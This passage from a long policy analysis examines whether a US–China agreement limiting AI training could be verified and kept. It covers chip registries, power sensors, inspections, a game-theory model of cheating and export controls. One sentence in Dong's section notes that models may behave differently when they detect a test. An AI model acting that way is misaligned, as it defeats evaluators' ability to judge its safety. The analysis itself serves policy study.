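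The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. But the figure applies only to sites that nobody is trying to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. Electricity records would narrow the search, but Chinese grid companies would have to supply them, and a steady 10-megawatt load could also come from a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine.

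How much a hidden site matters depends on the compute limit. Proposed ceilings for a single training run range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a site with 10,000 chips would pass 10²⁴ in three days and 10²⁵ in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷. A site with 100,000 chips would reach 10²⁷ in less than ten months. Satellites could therefore do a lot to support a high limit but would be of very little use for a low one. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that limits will have to fall over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute.

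*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes that the United States and China each verify compliance independently, using their own intelligence agencies. Each would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites and signals collection, as in Cold War treaties.

### Counting chips

Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking AI chips to searching for buildings. Each country would declare its data centres and the AI chips inside them, and owners would notify a registry whenever they sold or moved chips. They think governments could set up the registry within a year, although listing the millions of chips already in use would be difficult. New chips are easier to track because fewer than 20 factories make the most advanced ones.

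Chips already in China are a particular problem for a registry. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.1 million to China without naming an owner. McGuire accuses China of smuggling in American chips. A registry would probably need to offer an amnesty for smuggled chips, because a company that declared them would be confessing. China would also have to let outsiders monitor its chip factories, which it has spent heavily to build up.

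Inspectors could check these declarations by counting chips. If a data centre declared 50,000 chips but 500 were missing, inspectors who checked for 300 of the declared chips, chosen at random, would find at least one missing about 95 percent of the time. If only 50 were missing, they would do so about a quarter of the time. Spot checks are good at catching large diversions. Between visits, cameras and guarded exits would make it harder to move chips unnoticed.

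Scher and Thiergart consider this technically feasible today. It depends on China's political willingness to issue visas, allow access to the server halls and tolerate foreign cameras that run all year.

Inspectors could also restrict what the chips can do by controlling how machines connect to each other. Chips training a large model together have to exchange far more data than chips answering users' questions. Scher and Thiergart suggest groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones to everything else. These groups could still serve users but could not efficiently train a large model together. The method would need only minor changes to existing technology, and inspectors would not have to see any code.

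### Recording what the chips do

Inspectors can confirm during a visit that the chips are there, but not what the chips do afterward. Recording that activity requires either security features inside the chips or separate devices, such as taps on network cables and sensors that measure electricity use.

The sensors have become much better. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of one Nvidia chip, recorded the current during permitted work, and then trained a program to flag anything that looked different. The program caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, inspectors monitoring 10,000 chips would face more than 1,000 false alarms an hour.

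Kimpson tested only one chip, running a very small AI model, and did not test operators who adapt to the sensor. If someone tampered with the recording of permitted work, the program could miss hidden training without showing any fault, so inspectors would need to supervise that recording closely.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a tap that would record all traffic between a data centre and the outside world. The tap would make it hard to get the results of secret work out of the data centre, but it would not stop the work. Inspectors would still have to look for hidden transmitters.

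Researchers differ on when such devices could be ready. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a University of Oxford report by Harack, Trager and colleagues, estimates that specialists might design, build and install devices outside the chip in as little as several months, but that new features inside chips would take several years to reach a meaningful share of the world's stock. Scher and Thiergart estimate that it would take one to two years to develop a secure device that sits beside each chip, and about another year to manufacture it and fit it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues expect that governments could get round both kinds of technology until researchers make substantial progress.

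For an agreement with China, the slower estimates seem safer, because the devices would have to resist tampering by a government with permanent access to the building. Baker and colleagues also note that some chips may be too insecure to monitor and that their owners might have to replace them, which could raise the cost well beyond that of the devices.

Each government would also worry that the other had hidden a backdoor in the equipment. It is practically impossible to examine the whole structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues prefer separate devices partly because the two sides could make them together with older, simpler technology. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest giving each device two security processors, one made by each side, and locking the device if their outputs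 disagree. As a rough illustration, they suppose this might raise the cost of the security measures from 5 percent to 10 percent of the AI chip's cost.

### Re-running the work

Sensors may indicate that a company is training a model, but not which model or with what data. Inspectors could check both by repeating part of the training. Suppose a laboratory in Hangzhou declares that it spent 30 days training a weather model on 10,000 chips. During the training, it deposited digital fingerprints of its code, data and intermediate results. Inspectors choose a few segments of the training at random, and the laboratory sends the files for those segments to a data centre that both governments built and guard. Machines there compare the files with the fingerprints and repeat the calculation. The inspectors learn only whether the results match.

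The inspectors would then add up the chips' time. In 30 days, 10,000 chips provide 7.2 million hours of computing. If the inspectors can account for 6.9 million, the remaining 300,000 hours would allow about 4 × 10²³ operations, less than half of the strictest proposed limit. Three such months would together exceed that limit, so the inspectors would have to keep a running total.

Scher and Thiergart call a facility that both sides trust "a tall order". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) still lists this kind of proof among the methods that require research and development. Even an honest company may get slightly different numerical results when it repeats a calculation on different machines, so inspectors need a way to tell these differences from fraud. Harack and colleagues think the fingerprints could come from existing confidential-computing chips, from new network devices,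 or from both. If both were used, a flaw in one system would not defeat the whole check.

### Protecting people who talk

Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes and staff interviews the closest to ready, because they are fairly simple and have precedents. They are also the best ways to check compliance with the reporting rule, since an engineer may know about an incident that left no trace outside the company.

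How well whistleblowing works depends on how many people know a secret and how loyal they are. If 200 engineers knew about an illegal training run and each had a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 87 percent. If five people knew about an incident, the chance would be about 5 percent. Both estimates are probably too high, because a government would choose loyal people for secret work and those people would watch each other.

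China would have to change its laws, or at least make an exception to them. Its counter-espionage law, revised in 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security, so an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret data centre could easily face a spying charge. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* suggests that governments may need a further agreement so that persecuted AI whistleblowers qualify for protection abroad. That would help people who escape, but most potential witnesses would still be in China with their families.

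### Dong's case for proof before trust

Dong, a Tsinghua scholar, prefers repeatable tests to waiting for political trust, and points out that Cold War arms control went ahead without such trust by relying on seismic monitoring, satellite images and on-site inspections. Dong's tests would check models for attack code, dangerous knowledge and deception before release. After release, tamper-evident records would show what each model did and which tools it used.

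Dong also says that modern cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing a model's weights or data. It can do this for some simple facts, such as whether two files are identical, but the verification reports express much less confidence that it can prove what happened during an entire frontier training run.

Dong acknowledges that even with verification, governments would argue about where to draw red lines and who chose the test data. Arms control experience is only partly useful, because models are opaque, change quickly and may behave differently when they detect a test. A single certificate would therefore not be enough, and Dong calls for continuous, independent checks that rivals design together.

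These proposals mostly concern models and their records. Dong does not say that foreign inspectors should enter Chinese data centres, though checking compliance with a training limit would probably require it.

### Foreign inspectors already work in China

China's treatment of nuclear and chemical inspectors suggests what it might accept. In 1985, at the annual conference of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, China offered to open some civilian plants to inspection. According to the Los Angeles Times' *China, in Surprise Move, to Open Some Atomic Plants for Inspection*, China was the last of the five recognised nuclear powers to make such an offer. The IAEA dates the resulting agreement to September 1989.

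The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not oblige any of the five nuclear-weapon states it recognizes to accept inspections. China decides which sites to offer, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) chooses among them. In 2019 the safeguarded sites in China were a power reactor, a research reactor and an enrichment plant, according to Hiroshima for Peace. The IAEA does not publish the number of inspections in nuclear-armed states, so outsiders cannot tell how often inspectors visited these sites.

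In 2002 China became the first of the five nuclear weapon states to bring an Additional Protocol into force, as its Ministry of Foreign Affairs points out. The standard protocol gives inspectors wider access so that they can look for activities a country has not declared. Uribe, Sandoval and colleagues (2009) found in *A Comparison of the Additional Protocols of the Five Nuclear Weapon States* that China had removed every article on that wider access and on environmental sampling over large areas. The remaining articles mostly covered information about China's dealings with countries that have no nuclear weapons. Russia removed the same articles, while Britain and France kept some of the access.

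The IAEA's findings are therefore narrow. For 2024, it concluded that nuclear material in "selected facilities" in the five countries had stayed in peaceful use or left safeguards as the agreements allowed, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

Chemical inspections are a closer precedent for AI because most take place at ordinary companies. By the end of 2024, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) had carried out 701 inspections in China, more than in any other member state, according to the State Council Information Office's *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025). Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial sites, where inspectors check each plant against what China has declared about it.

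According to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, a national body coordinates inspection visits, an office in MIIT handles daily business, and provinces have their own offices. MIIT also oversees computing hardware and two of the institutes in China's AI safety network, so it would be a natural host for AI inspectors.

In a position paper for the OPCW, the People's Republic of China (2023) said that during the COVID-19 pandemic it had set up five temporary entry points and received inspectors during public holidays. It also wanted simpler procedures, less "arbitrary discretion" in judging the results, and fewer repeat visits to plants that make certain widely used chemicals. The government seems more interested in making inspections less trouble than in stopping them.

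The Chemical Weapons Convention also allows a member to demand a "challenge inspection" of a suspected secret site at short notice, but no member has ever done so. China has accepted hundreds of visits to sites it declared, but it removed the nuclear provisions for finding undeclared activities. To verify a limit on AI training, inspectors would need to check declared sites and look for undeclared ones.

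### American data centres would have to open too

The United States would be asking for access that it has been reluctant to give. It accepted the full text of the nuclear Additional Protocol but added a national security exclusion, which lets it refuse access to defence-related activities without giving a reason. Uribe and colleagues suggest that preparing laboratories for inspection may be why American ratification took eleven years. A similar exclusion in an AI agreement could leave a large gap in inspections, because American cloud companies serve the armed forces as well as private customers.

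Both sides have good reason to fear espionage. An American company would worry that Chinese inspectors might learn how it connects its chips or get close to the weights of an unreleased model. Chinese officials would worry that Washington could use a full list of data centres to judge how well its export controls were working and to choose targets in a war. MIRI wants countries to declare their chips, but it also wants a right to attack the facilities of states that pursue superintelligence, which is unlikely to reassure Chinese officials.

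*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) cites an argument that arms control is rare because proving compliance can make a country less secure. Delaying access to protect secrets is also risky. Gan's model suggests that as chips accumulate during a pause, each side has less time to respond to a secret advance by the other.

Harack and colleagues would reduce the risk by automating most of the checks and revealing only the results. They also advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. Both measures would help, but governments would have to choose sites for the data centres long before they had an agreement.

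### Is an agreement "impossible to verify"?

McGuire writes that any agreement limiting China's AI "would be impossible to verify". Harack and colleagues agree that governments cannot verify rules on data-centre computing today, but conclude that they could after five years of serious effort.

McGuire gives no technical reason why verification would be impossible, arguing instead that Beijing wants to catch up, distrusts arms control and would not accept real limits. McGuire also predicts that China would be far more likely to comply if the United States had a much larger lead, because Beijing "would fear detection and reprisal by Washington". But Beijing would have no reason to fear detection if verification were impossible. McGuire's underlying objection seems to be that China would not allow effective checks.

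Harack and colleagues assume that governments are willing, and say that most AI computing will remain unverifiable without political will. The disagreement is therefore about whether Beijing would ever admit the inspectors and equipment that verification needs. The chemical inspections count against McGuire's pessimism, while the articles that China removed from its nuclear protocol support it. A trial would provide better evidence than either precedent. Washington and Beijing could each open one civilian data centre to the other's inspectors for a year. If China refused that offer, McGuire's case would be considerably stronger.

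Even if China were willing to be checked, hidden computing capacity could be hard to find. Koopmanschap and Barten consider this the weakest part of verification, and the five-year estimate is most convincing for data centres that China declares. Intelligence agencies and whistleblowers would have to find the others. Outsiders can already test Chinese models with open weights, however, so checking compliance is not impossible for every rule.

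### Compliance without a shared aim

If China accepted all these methods and inspectors found no violation in ten years, they would have good evidence that China had complied. But they wouldn't know whether its officials shared the aim or only expected to be caught if they cheated. Better verification makes the motive harder to discover, because a government with no chance to cheat unnoticed doesn't reveal whether it would.

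## What would give China's leaders a reason to commit and keep to it?

China's leaders would commit to limits on AI, and keep to them, only if they expected to be better off doing so. Inspectors can catch a government that cheats, but inspection doesn't give it a reason to sign. Some of the leaders' interests favour an agreement, and others make them wary of one.

### What Beijing fears and what it wants

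The Party's best reason for caution is its own survival. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten Party rule, and that Beijing probably thinks a hurried American laboratory is more likely to release one than a Chinese laboratory it supervises. This is an American think tank's guess at what Chinese leaders believe, but Chinese writing gives it some support. On the eve of the Beijing summit, the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a think tank with long-standing ties to the Ministry of State Security, published an essay on the subject. According to Concordia AI, the essay warned of nuclear, biological and financial crises if people lose control of AI, and argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective framework.

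A leader who expects the accident to happen in California has good reason to want American restraint, and less reason to restrain Hangzhou.

Terrorists and criminals are an easier subject, because neither China nor the United States wants them to have AI that can attack banks or design pathogens. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University counts such attacks among the most pressing cross-border risks. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets Treasury Secretary Bessent's focus on non-state actors as a shift from the two states' rivalry to a threat they share.

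China's leaders also want AI to help a slowing economy with an ageing population. Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Elites Voice AI Skepticism* cites Ji Mo, an economist at DBS Bank, who thinks AI can "partially offset" problems such as ageing. More and more Chinese academics and engineers doubt this, and the leadership is starting to listen to them. *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes a cycle since 2017 in which China shifts the balance between control and growth according to how it judges its technology and economy. In April 2023, for example, regulators published strict draft rules for generative AI, then softened them by July, when Chinese companies were trailing ChatGPT and the economy was weak.

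National pride matters too. In 2025 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, spoke of getting Chinese developers "addicted to the American technology stack". This reminded Chinese listeners of the Opium Wars, according to openDemocracy's *China's AI optimism is rooted in the fear of falling behind*, and many of them regard the founders of Huawei and DeepSeek as national heroes. A Chinese leader who accepted an American limit on such companies would have to justify it at home.

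All this adds to a suspicion that foreigners use AI safety as a pretext for holding China back. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay calling on the AI industry to slow down. He also asked Washington to stop the sale of powerful chips to China and to crack down on distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a more capable one. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry took his proposals as evidence of an American drive for "technological hegemony". Xiao pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open models. Another commentator, Xiang Ligang, objected that Amodei wanted to restrict China's computing power now and have its cooperation later. In Global Times, *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026) quoted experts who thought American supporters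 and opponents of a slowdown both wanted to contain China.

Chinese specialists are less hostile than these statements suggest. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2026) found that official criticism was mostly about how Amodei had written about China and hardly addressed the slowdown itself. The wider policy and technology community was sceptical of Amodei's motives and doubted that a slowdown could work, but some influential people told Sheehan and Zhuang privately that they were interested in slowing development as one response to frontier risks. Amodei's earlier essay on the dangers of AI had found a more receptive Chinese audience in January, when an influential WeChat account summarised it faithfully and earnestly, according to AI Frontiers' *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (2026).

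### The conditions Chinese writers set

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University sets three conditions for cooperation with the United States: reciprocity, bounded scope and openness. Reciprocity means both countries share incident reports and testing methods, and neither writes the rules for the other. Bounded scope limits an agreement to serious dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control and threats to critical infrastructure. Cai worries that "AI security" could otherwise justify restrictions on civilian AI, open-source models, cloud services and the movement of scientists. Openness means poorer countries take part, so that a few technological powers do not form a closed group.

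Xiao thinks talk of an "AI race" increases mistrust and weakens the incentive to be careful. She would begin with cooperation only in narrow areas "where interests overlap and risks are clearly shared". Her proposals would satisfy Cai's conditions on reciprocity and scope, but talks between two governments do little for openness.

Shortly before the September talks, China's state broadcaster published a post that many observers took as Beijing's terms. The broadcaster asked the two sides to separate security threats from technological competition. It also asked Washington to prove that its rules bind American companies, by publishing those rules and submitting the companies to outside audits. The Center for American Progress considers the second demand mostly met, because Washington has already delayed some American releases and an Illinois law will require independent audits from 2028. That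 assessment is too generous, because the broadcaster asked for public rules and the federal framework for reviewing models is secret.

### Restraint as a repeated game

A simple model shows how these interests affect whether an agreement lasts. Suppose each year China can either keep to a limit on AI training or secretly break it, and the United States keeps to the limit until it catches China cheating, after which cooperation ends for good. A year of mutual restraint is worth *R* to China, a year of undetected cheating is worth *T*, and each year after the agreement collapses is worth *P*, where *T* is the largest of the three and *P* the smallest. The weight *d*, between 0 and 1, is how much next year counts compared with this one, and *q* is the chance that the United States detects a year of cheating.

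By cheating for a year, China gains *T* − *R*. With probability *q*, it then loses *R* − *P* in every later year. The weights on those later years add up to *d* / (1 − *d*), so restraint holds if

*dq* / (1 − *d*) ≥ (*T* − *R*) / (*R* − *P*).

With *T* = 5, *R* = 3, *P* = 1 and *d* = 0.8, the right-hand side is 1 and *d* / (1 − *d*) is 4, so China keeps to the limit if the chance of detection is at least 0.25 a year. If a new method makes secret training more valuable and raises *T* to 9, the chance must be at least 0.75. These numbers are illustrative, but such a change may mean that inspectors who were good enough one year are inadequate the next.

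American unreliability has a similar effect. If there is also a one-in-five chance each year that the United States will quit regardless of what China does, the future benefits of restraint shrink. Even with *T* at 5, the chance of detection must then be at least 0.56.

If China's leaders believe that an agreement would freeze them in second place, the payoff from mutual restraint (*R*) may be no better for them than the payoff from no restraint on either side (*P*), and no amount of inspection will keep them in the agreement. This is why suspicion of containment is so damaging. But if they believe that a secret training run might escape their own control, the payoff from cheating while the other side complies (*T*) may be lower than *R*, and they will keep to the limit even without monitoring.

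The model treats China as a single actor, although a city or a company may cheat against Beijing's wishes. It also leaves out false alarms, which under its rules would permanently end a sound agreement. In practice, governments often respond to a breach with a protest or a small penalty, which makes an agreement less fragile but deters cheating less. Finally, the model assumes that there is always a next year. If secret training could produce a system powerful enough to win the contest outright, the threat to stop cooperating afterwards would not deter anyone.

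### Would making its own chips free China to defect?

"Local Detours", the post that called Chinese buy-in central, predicts that China will be more tempted to defect once it can make its own advanced chips. In its scenario, Chinese factories start producing these chips at scale, and the leadership decides that advanced AI is worth more than the treaty. China then begins secret development, the United States responds in kind, and the treaty collapses.

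In the model, self-sufficiency would raise *P*, because China would no longer lose a foreign supply of chips when the agreement ended. It would also raise *T*, because a secret project would have more chips to use. If *P* rose from 1 to 2 and *T* from 5 to 6, the required chance of detection would increase from 0.25 to 0.75. Detection would also become harder unless foreign inspectors could monitor Chinese chip factories.

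But the argument depends on China receiving chips for as long as it keeps the agreement. Washington now restricts them whatever China does about safety, so Beijing would have little access to lose by breaking an agreement. Beijing has also been reluctant to depend on American chips. In May 2026 Reuters reported that the US Commerce Department had approved about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips each. Later that month, Fudan University noted that Nvidia had delivered none. The US required a share of the revenue and testing on American soil, which made the Chinese side fear tampering and hidden backdoors. Trump said that China had chosen not to buy the chips because it wanted to develop its own.

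Self-sufficiency could even make an agreement more attractive. If China had caught up, it would have less reason to fear that a limit on training would lock in an American lead, so *R* would rise too. If *R* went from 3 to 4 along with the other changes, the required chance of detection would fall back to 0.25. China also maintained its restraint on nuclear exports while it became much stronger. "Local Detours" is right that growing strength can increase the temptation to leave, but whether Beijing still likes the agreement by then matters at least as much.

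China is far from self-sufficient in AI chips. McGuire estimated in spring 2026 that China would produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power that year as American companies. Fudan reports that Chinese products made up over 41 percent of the AI accelerator chips shipped in China in 2025. These figures are compatible because Fudan's measures share of a market that export controls have kept small, and it counts weak and powerful chips equally.

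### How much leverage Washington has

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones vary widely. McGuire put the gap at eight months. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* put it at two or three months, down from 12 to 14, even though Washington had been tightening its chip controls. In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind. Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Fudan cites a Stanford report in which the best American model led the best Chinese one by only 2.7 percent in March 2026 on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. These votes can easily miss a gap in harder work such as hacking, and they exclude models that companies have not released.

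The American rule of November 2026 closes an important way around the chip controls. Chinese companies had been renting American chips in data centres outside China instead of importing them. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that suppliers now need a licence if they know advanced chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China.

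The rule sets the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance, equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 760 of them would need about five months to match MIRI's estimate of the computing behind DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. Chinese companies can still rent enough chips for small projects without triggering the rule, but far too few for a frontier model. Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand.

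The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The Treasury also leads the American side of the AI dialogue, so Chinese negotiators will find it hard to believe that chips and safety are separate subjects.

The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives an early account of the effects, citing unnamed sources. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all foreign computing power. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November. It missed that date, and the new rule could delay the model until early 2027 or later.

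But the rule was only a week old, and one source partly blamed better American defences against distillation for the delay so far. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 documents showing how Chinese organisations had used distillation to make up for scarce chips. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* also describes pressure from both directions. Z.ai still released GLM-5.4 in the same week. The model has 750 billion parameters and, according to the company, performs like models with 2 to 3 trillion.

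### Maximum pressure

McGuire wants Washington to use this leverage fully by closing every loophole in its export controls, extending the American lead to 18 or 24 months, and limiting talks to safety. McGuire expects that Beijing would then see American AI as such a serious threat that it would accept an agreement in return for even modest limits on American capabilities, and would keep to it for fear of reprisal. In the model's terms, a shortage of chips lowers *T* and a stronger rival lowers *P*.

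The alternatives, which McGuire considers reckless, are for Washington to let China catch up and hope it acts in good faith, or to wait for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis. Within nine months of the 1962 crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

Anthropic agrees about the lead, but its main concern is how authoritarian governments could use AI. Its *2028* (2026) argues that they could repress people on a new scale and change the balance of power, and that there is little time left to prevent this. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* questions the timing, noting that Amodei had earlier expected AI this powerful in 2026 or 2027. A delay of a year or two is small, but timing matters to the strategy because export controls encourage China to build its own chip industry, so they work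 best if the decisive years come soon.

The plan's success could make an agreement harder to reach. A United States two years ahead would have little reason to accept limits on its own models, and McGuire acknowledges that China would have little leverage in the talks. Beijing might conclude that signing would keep it behind for good, in which case *R* would fall along with *P*. The nuclear precedent is mixed. The United States was far ahead of the Soviet Union in 1963, when they agreed on the hotline and the partial test ban, but neither measure limited how many weapons they could have. They first capped their long-range missiles in 1972, after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up.

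Pressure may also make Chinese laboratories less careful in the short term. Singer and Sheehan's cycle suggests that Chinese regulators ease controls when they think the country is behind, and pressure could widen that gap. McGuire could reply that a laboratory with few chips is less dangerous, even if it is careless, than a careful one with many.

### Trading chips for safety

Export controls that hurt China whether or not it keeps an agreement do not make it more likely to comply. If they lower *T*, *R* and *P* by the same amount, the condition for restraint does not change. Supporters of a trade would therefore offer China chips for as long as it met its safety commitments, so that it would lose the supply if it broke them.

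But chips also make cheating more profitable. Suppose a deal raised *R* from 3 to 4, but gave China enough chips to raise *T* from 5 to 9. The required chance of detection would rise from 0.25 to about 0.42, making restraint harder to sustain. Washington also cannot take back chips it has already shipped.

Rented computing power would be safer to offer, because a data centre in Malaysia can cut off a customer within hours. The November rule restricts this access through licences, which Washington could in principle grant to Chinese companies that met safety conditions, though the official announcement includes no such plan.

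Singer thinks Washington should reject any exchange of chips for safety, as it did in 2024, when the Chinese delegation in Geneva pressed for an end to export controls. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026) makes a fuller case against such an exchange. It argues that nobody yet knows how to keep advanced AI safe, so progress depends on people who want to solve the problem, and a government that treats safety as a concession will work on it half-heartedly. This is convincing for research and testing, but less so for a limit on training, which a reluctant government can obey by leaving its machines switched off.

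China may not want the trade either. Fudan's analysis calls chips the most easily verified test of both sides' sincerity in the AI talks, so Chinese negotiators are likely to keep raising them. But it also says China is unlikely to accept "conditional approval" in place of fair market access, and a chip supply that Washington could withdraw after a breach would be conditional.

### Narrow talks and parallel action

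Singer proposes that the two governments discuss only the most extreme risks, starting with how to test for them. They could compare how they organise red teams, which attack a model to find its weaknesses. They should not share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology or reveal how they get models to disclose sensitive data. American developers understand the models best, so they would advise their government, but officials would have to allow for the companies' interests. Singer is hopeful because China has invested more in safety since 2024. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the Shanghai AI Laboratory's tests for extreme risks had produced results similar to his company's.

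Sheehan calls his approach "AI safety in parallel". China and the United States would each reduce the risks at home because their own security required it, whatever the other did, and a binding agreement would be a bonus. The governments would still exchange warnings and testing methods. If a technique made a model 25 percent safer and only 2 percent more capable, Sheehan would probably want even an adversary to have it. He also thinks Washington could learn from China's experience with registering and testing models, without copying its censorship.

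Talks of this kind do not require either side to trust the other's promises. When Chinese officials say they are testing for a danger, American specialists can ask how, and the answers often show whether anyone has thought seriously about it. Washington can use those answers to judge what Chinese officials understand, but not to predict what they will do.

McGuire, Singer and Sheehan all support a dialogue confined to safety and oppose bargaining over chips in it. They disagree mainly about whether such talks can achieve much before the United States has a larger lead.

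Parallel action works best when a country's carelessness would hurt that country itself. In the model, *T* is then below *R*, and neither country needs to threaten the other. Evidence can help persuade a government that it is in this position. The Center for American Progress wanted American officials to open the September talks with a technical briefing on the Hugging Face attack, followed by questions from the Chinese side. It also wanted both countries to publish their latest research on controlling AI. The American research could make Chinese models safer even if China published nothing in return.

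Neither approach does much to secure restraint that would make a country fall behind in the AI race. Sheehan accepts that parallel action may not be enough and that governments would then have to adapt quickly. They might not have time, since negotiating inspections and installing equipment would take years.

### A share of the benefits and a hand in the rules

"Local Detours" suggests making the agreement itself more valuable to China. Members could get access to markets, a role in joint research and exclusive use of the safest advanced models. They would also agree in advance to share some of the wealth if one of them built a safe and hugely profitable AI. In the model, this raises *R*, which sharply lowers the required chance of detection. With *T* at 5, raising *R* from 3 to 4 cuts it from 0.25 to about 0.08.

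The promise to share wealth is also hard to believe, because the country that built such a system would have to hand over part of the proceeds when it needed the others least. Beijing would have to trust a future American government to share, and Washington would have to trust Beijing to do the same. Benefits that arrive every year, such as market access, would be more credible and easier to withdraw if a country broke the agreement.

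Giving China a part in writing the rules would require a smaller concession from Washington, appeal to China's wish for status and help meet Cai's condition of reciprocity. The Trump administration has been doing the opposite. Fudan's analysis quotes Bessent's plan to put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI models and then "roll those out to the world". One risk of co-authorship is that China could weaken the rules while helping to write them.

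### MIRI's draft agreement, with two countries in charge

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes the agreement that would give Beijing the most status but also restrict it the most. The United States and China would be the first members of the Executive Council that governs the agreement. Countries that join would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those above 10²². Anyone with computing power equal to more than 16 H100 chips would have to keep it in a monitored facility. These restrictions could last for decades.

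Members would also restrict research, because better methods would otherwise undermine the limits on computing. The computing needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is too little to require monitoring.

The draft has attractions for China because it would end the American lead, an outcome the MIRI researchers openly list among its drawbacks, and give Beijing equal authority over the rules. That fits Cai's condition of reciprocity well, but the draft does poorly on her other two conditions. Its limits on research and on fairly small groups of chips go far beyond a bounded list of dangers, and its council, which would start with two members, looks very much like the closed club she warns against, even if others could join later.

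Whether China's leaders would commit to the draft agreement and keep to it depends on what they believe about superintelligence. If they think it would probably kill everyone, they have no reason to train it in secret, and the agreement needs little enforcement. But if they think it would bring wealth and military power, joining would mean giving up very large gains for decades. MIRI's researchers acknowledge that the political will does not yet exist. The early steps of their staged plan would look much like what Singer and Sheehan recommend.

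### What would favour one strategy over another

| Strategy | Evidence in its favour | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum pressure | The gap widens and Beijing accepts limits it had refused | The gap widens and Beijing leaves the talks, or closes the gap with its own chips |
| Chips for safety | Chinese companies accept safety conditions and carry them out at some cost | They refuse the conditions, or take the chips and only file paperwork |
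| Narrow talks | A shared test leads a developer to change or delay a release | Several rounds of talks produce no agreed test |
| Parallel action | Each country tightens its own rules after an accident | Each relaxes its rules when the other pulls ahead |
| Shared benefits and rule-writing | China accepts a burdensome rule that it helped to write | China takes the role and weakens every limit |
| MIRI's draft | Both leaderships treat superintelligence as a threat to themselves and slow their own largest projects | They call for human control and keep expanding those projects |

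The licensing deadline in February 2027 will begin a rough test of whether maximum pressure works. McGuire can fairly attribute the narrow gap of early 2026 to loopholes, and the new rule closes a large one. If Chinese laboratories fall well behind during 2027 and Beijing still shows no interest in limits, loopholes will no longer be enough to explain that lack of interest.

A change in China's position would be harder to interpret, because a serious accident or a new American offer could have the same effect as a shortage of chips. Comparing how China behaves on different subjects under the same pressure would help. If Chinese officials worked seriously on incident reports during a bitter quarrel over chips but still refused to discuss training limits, that would favour Singer and Sheehan. If they cooperated on neither until the gap became alarming, and then on both, that would favour McGuire.

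## Would the Chinese military be bound?

China's Commerce Ministry negotiates with Washington on AI, and the CAC and MIIT regulate it at home. None of them can command the People's Liberation Army (PLA), which answers to the Central Military Commission, a Party body that Xi Jinping chairs. China's Data Security Law leaves the commission to write the rules on military data. By January 2026, investigations of senior generals had reduced the commission to Xi and one other member, so a foreign government seeking a military commitment would need Xi's personal agreement.

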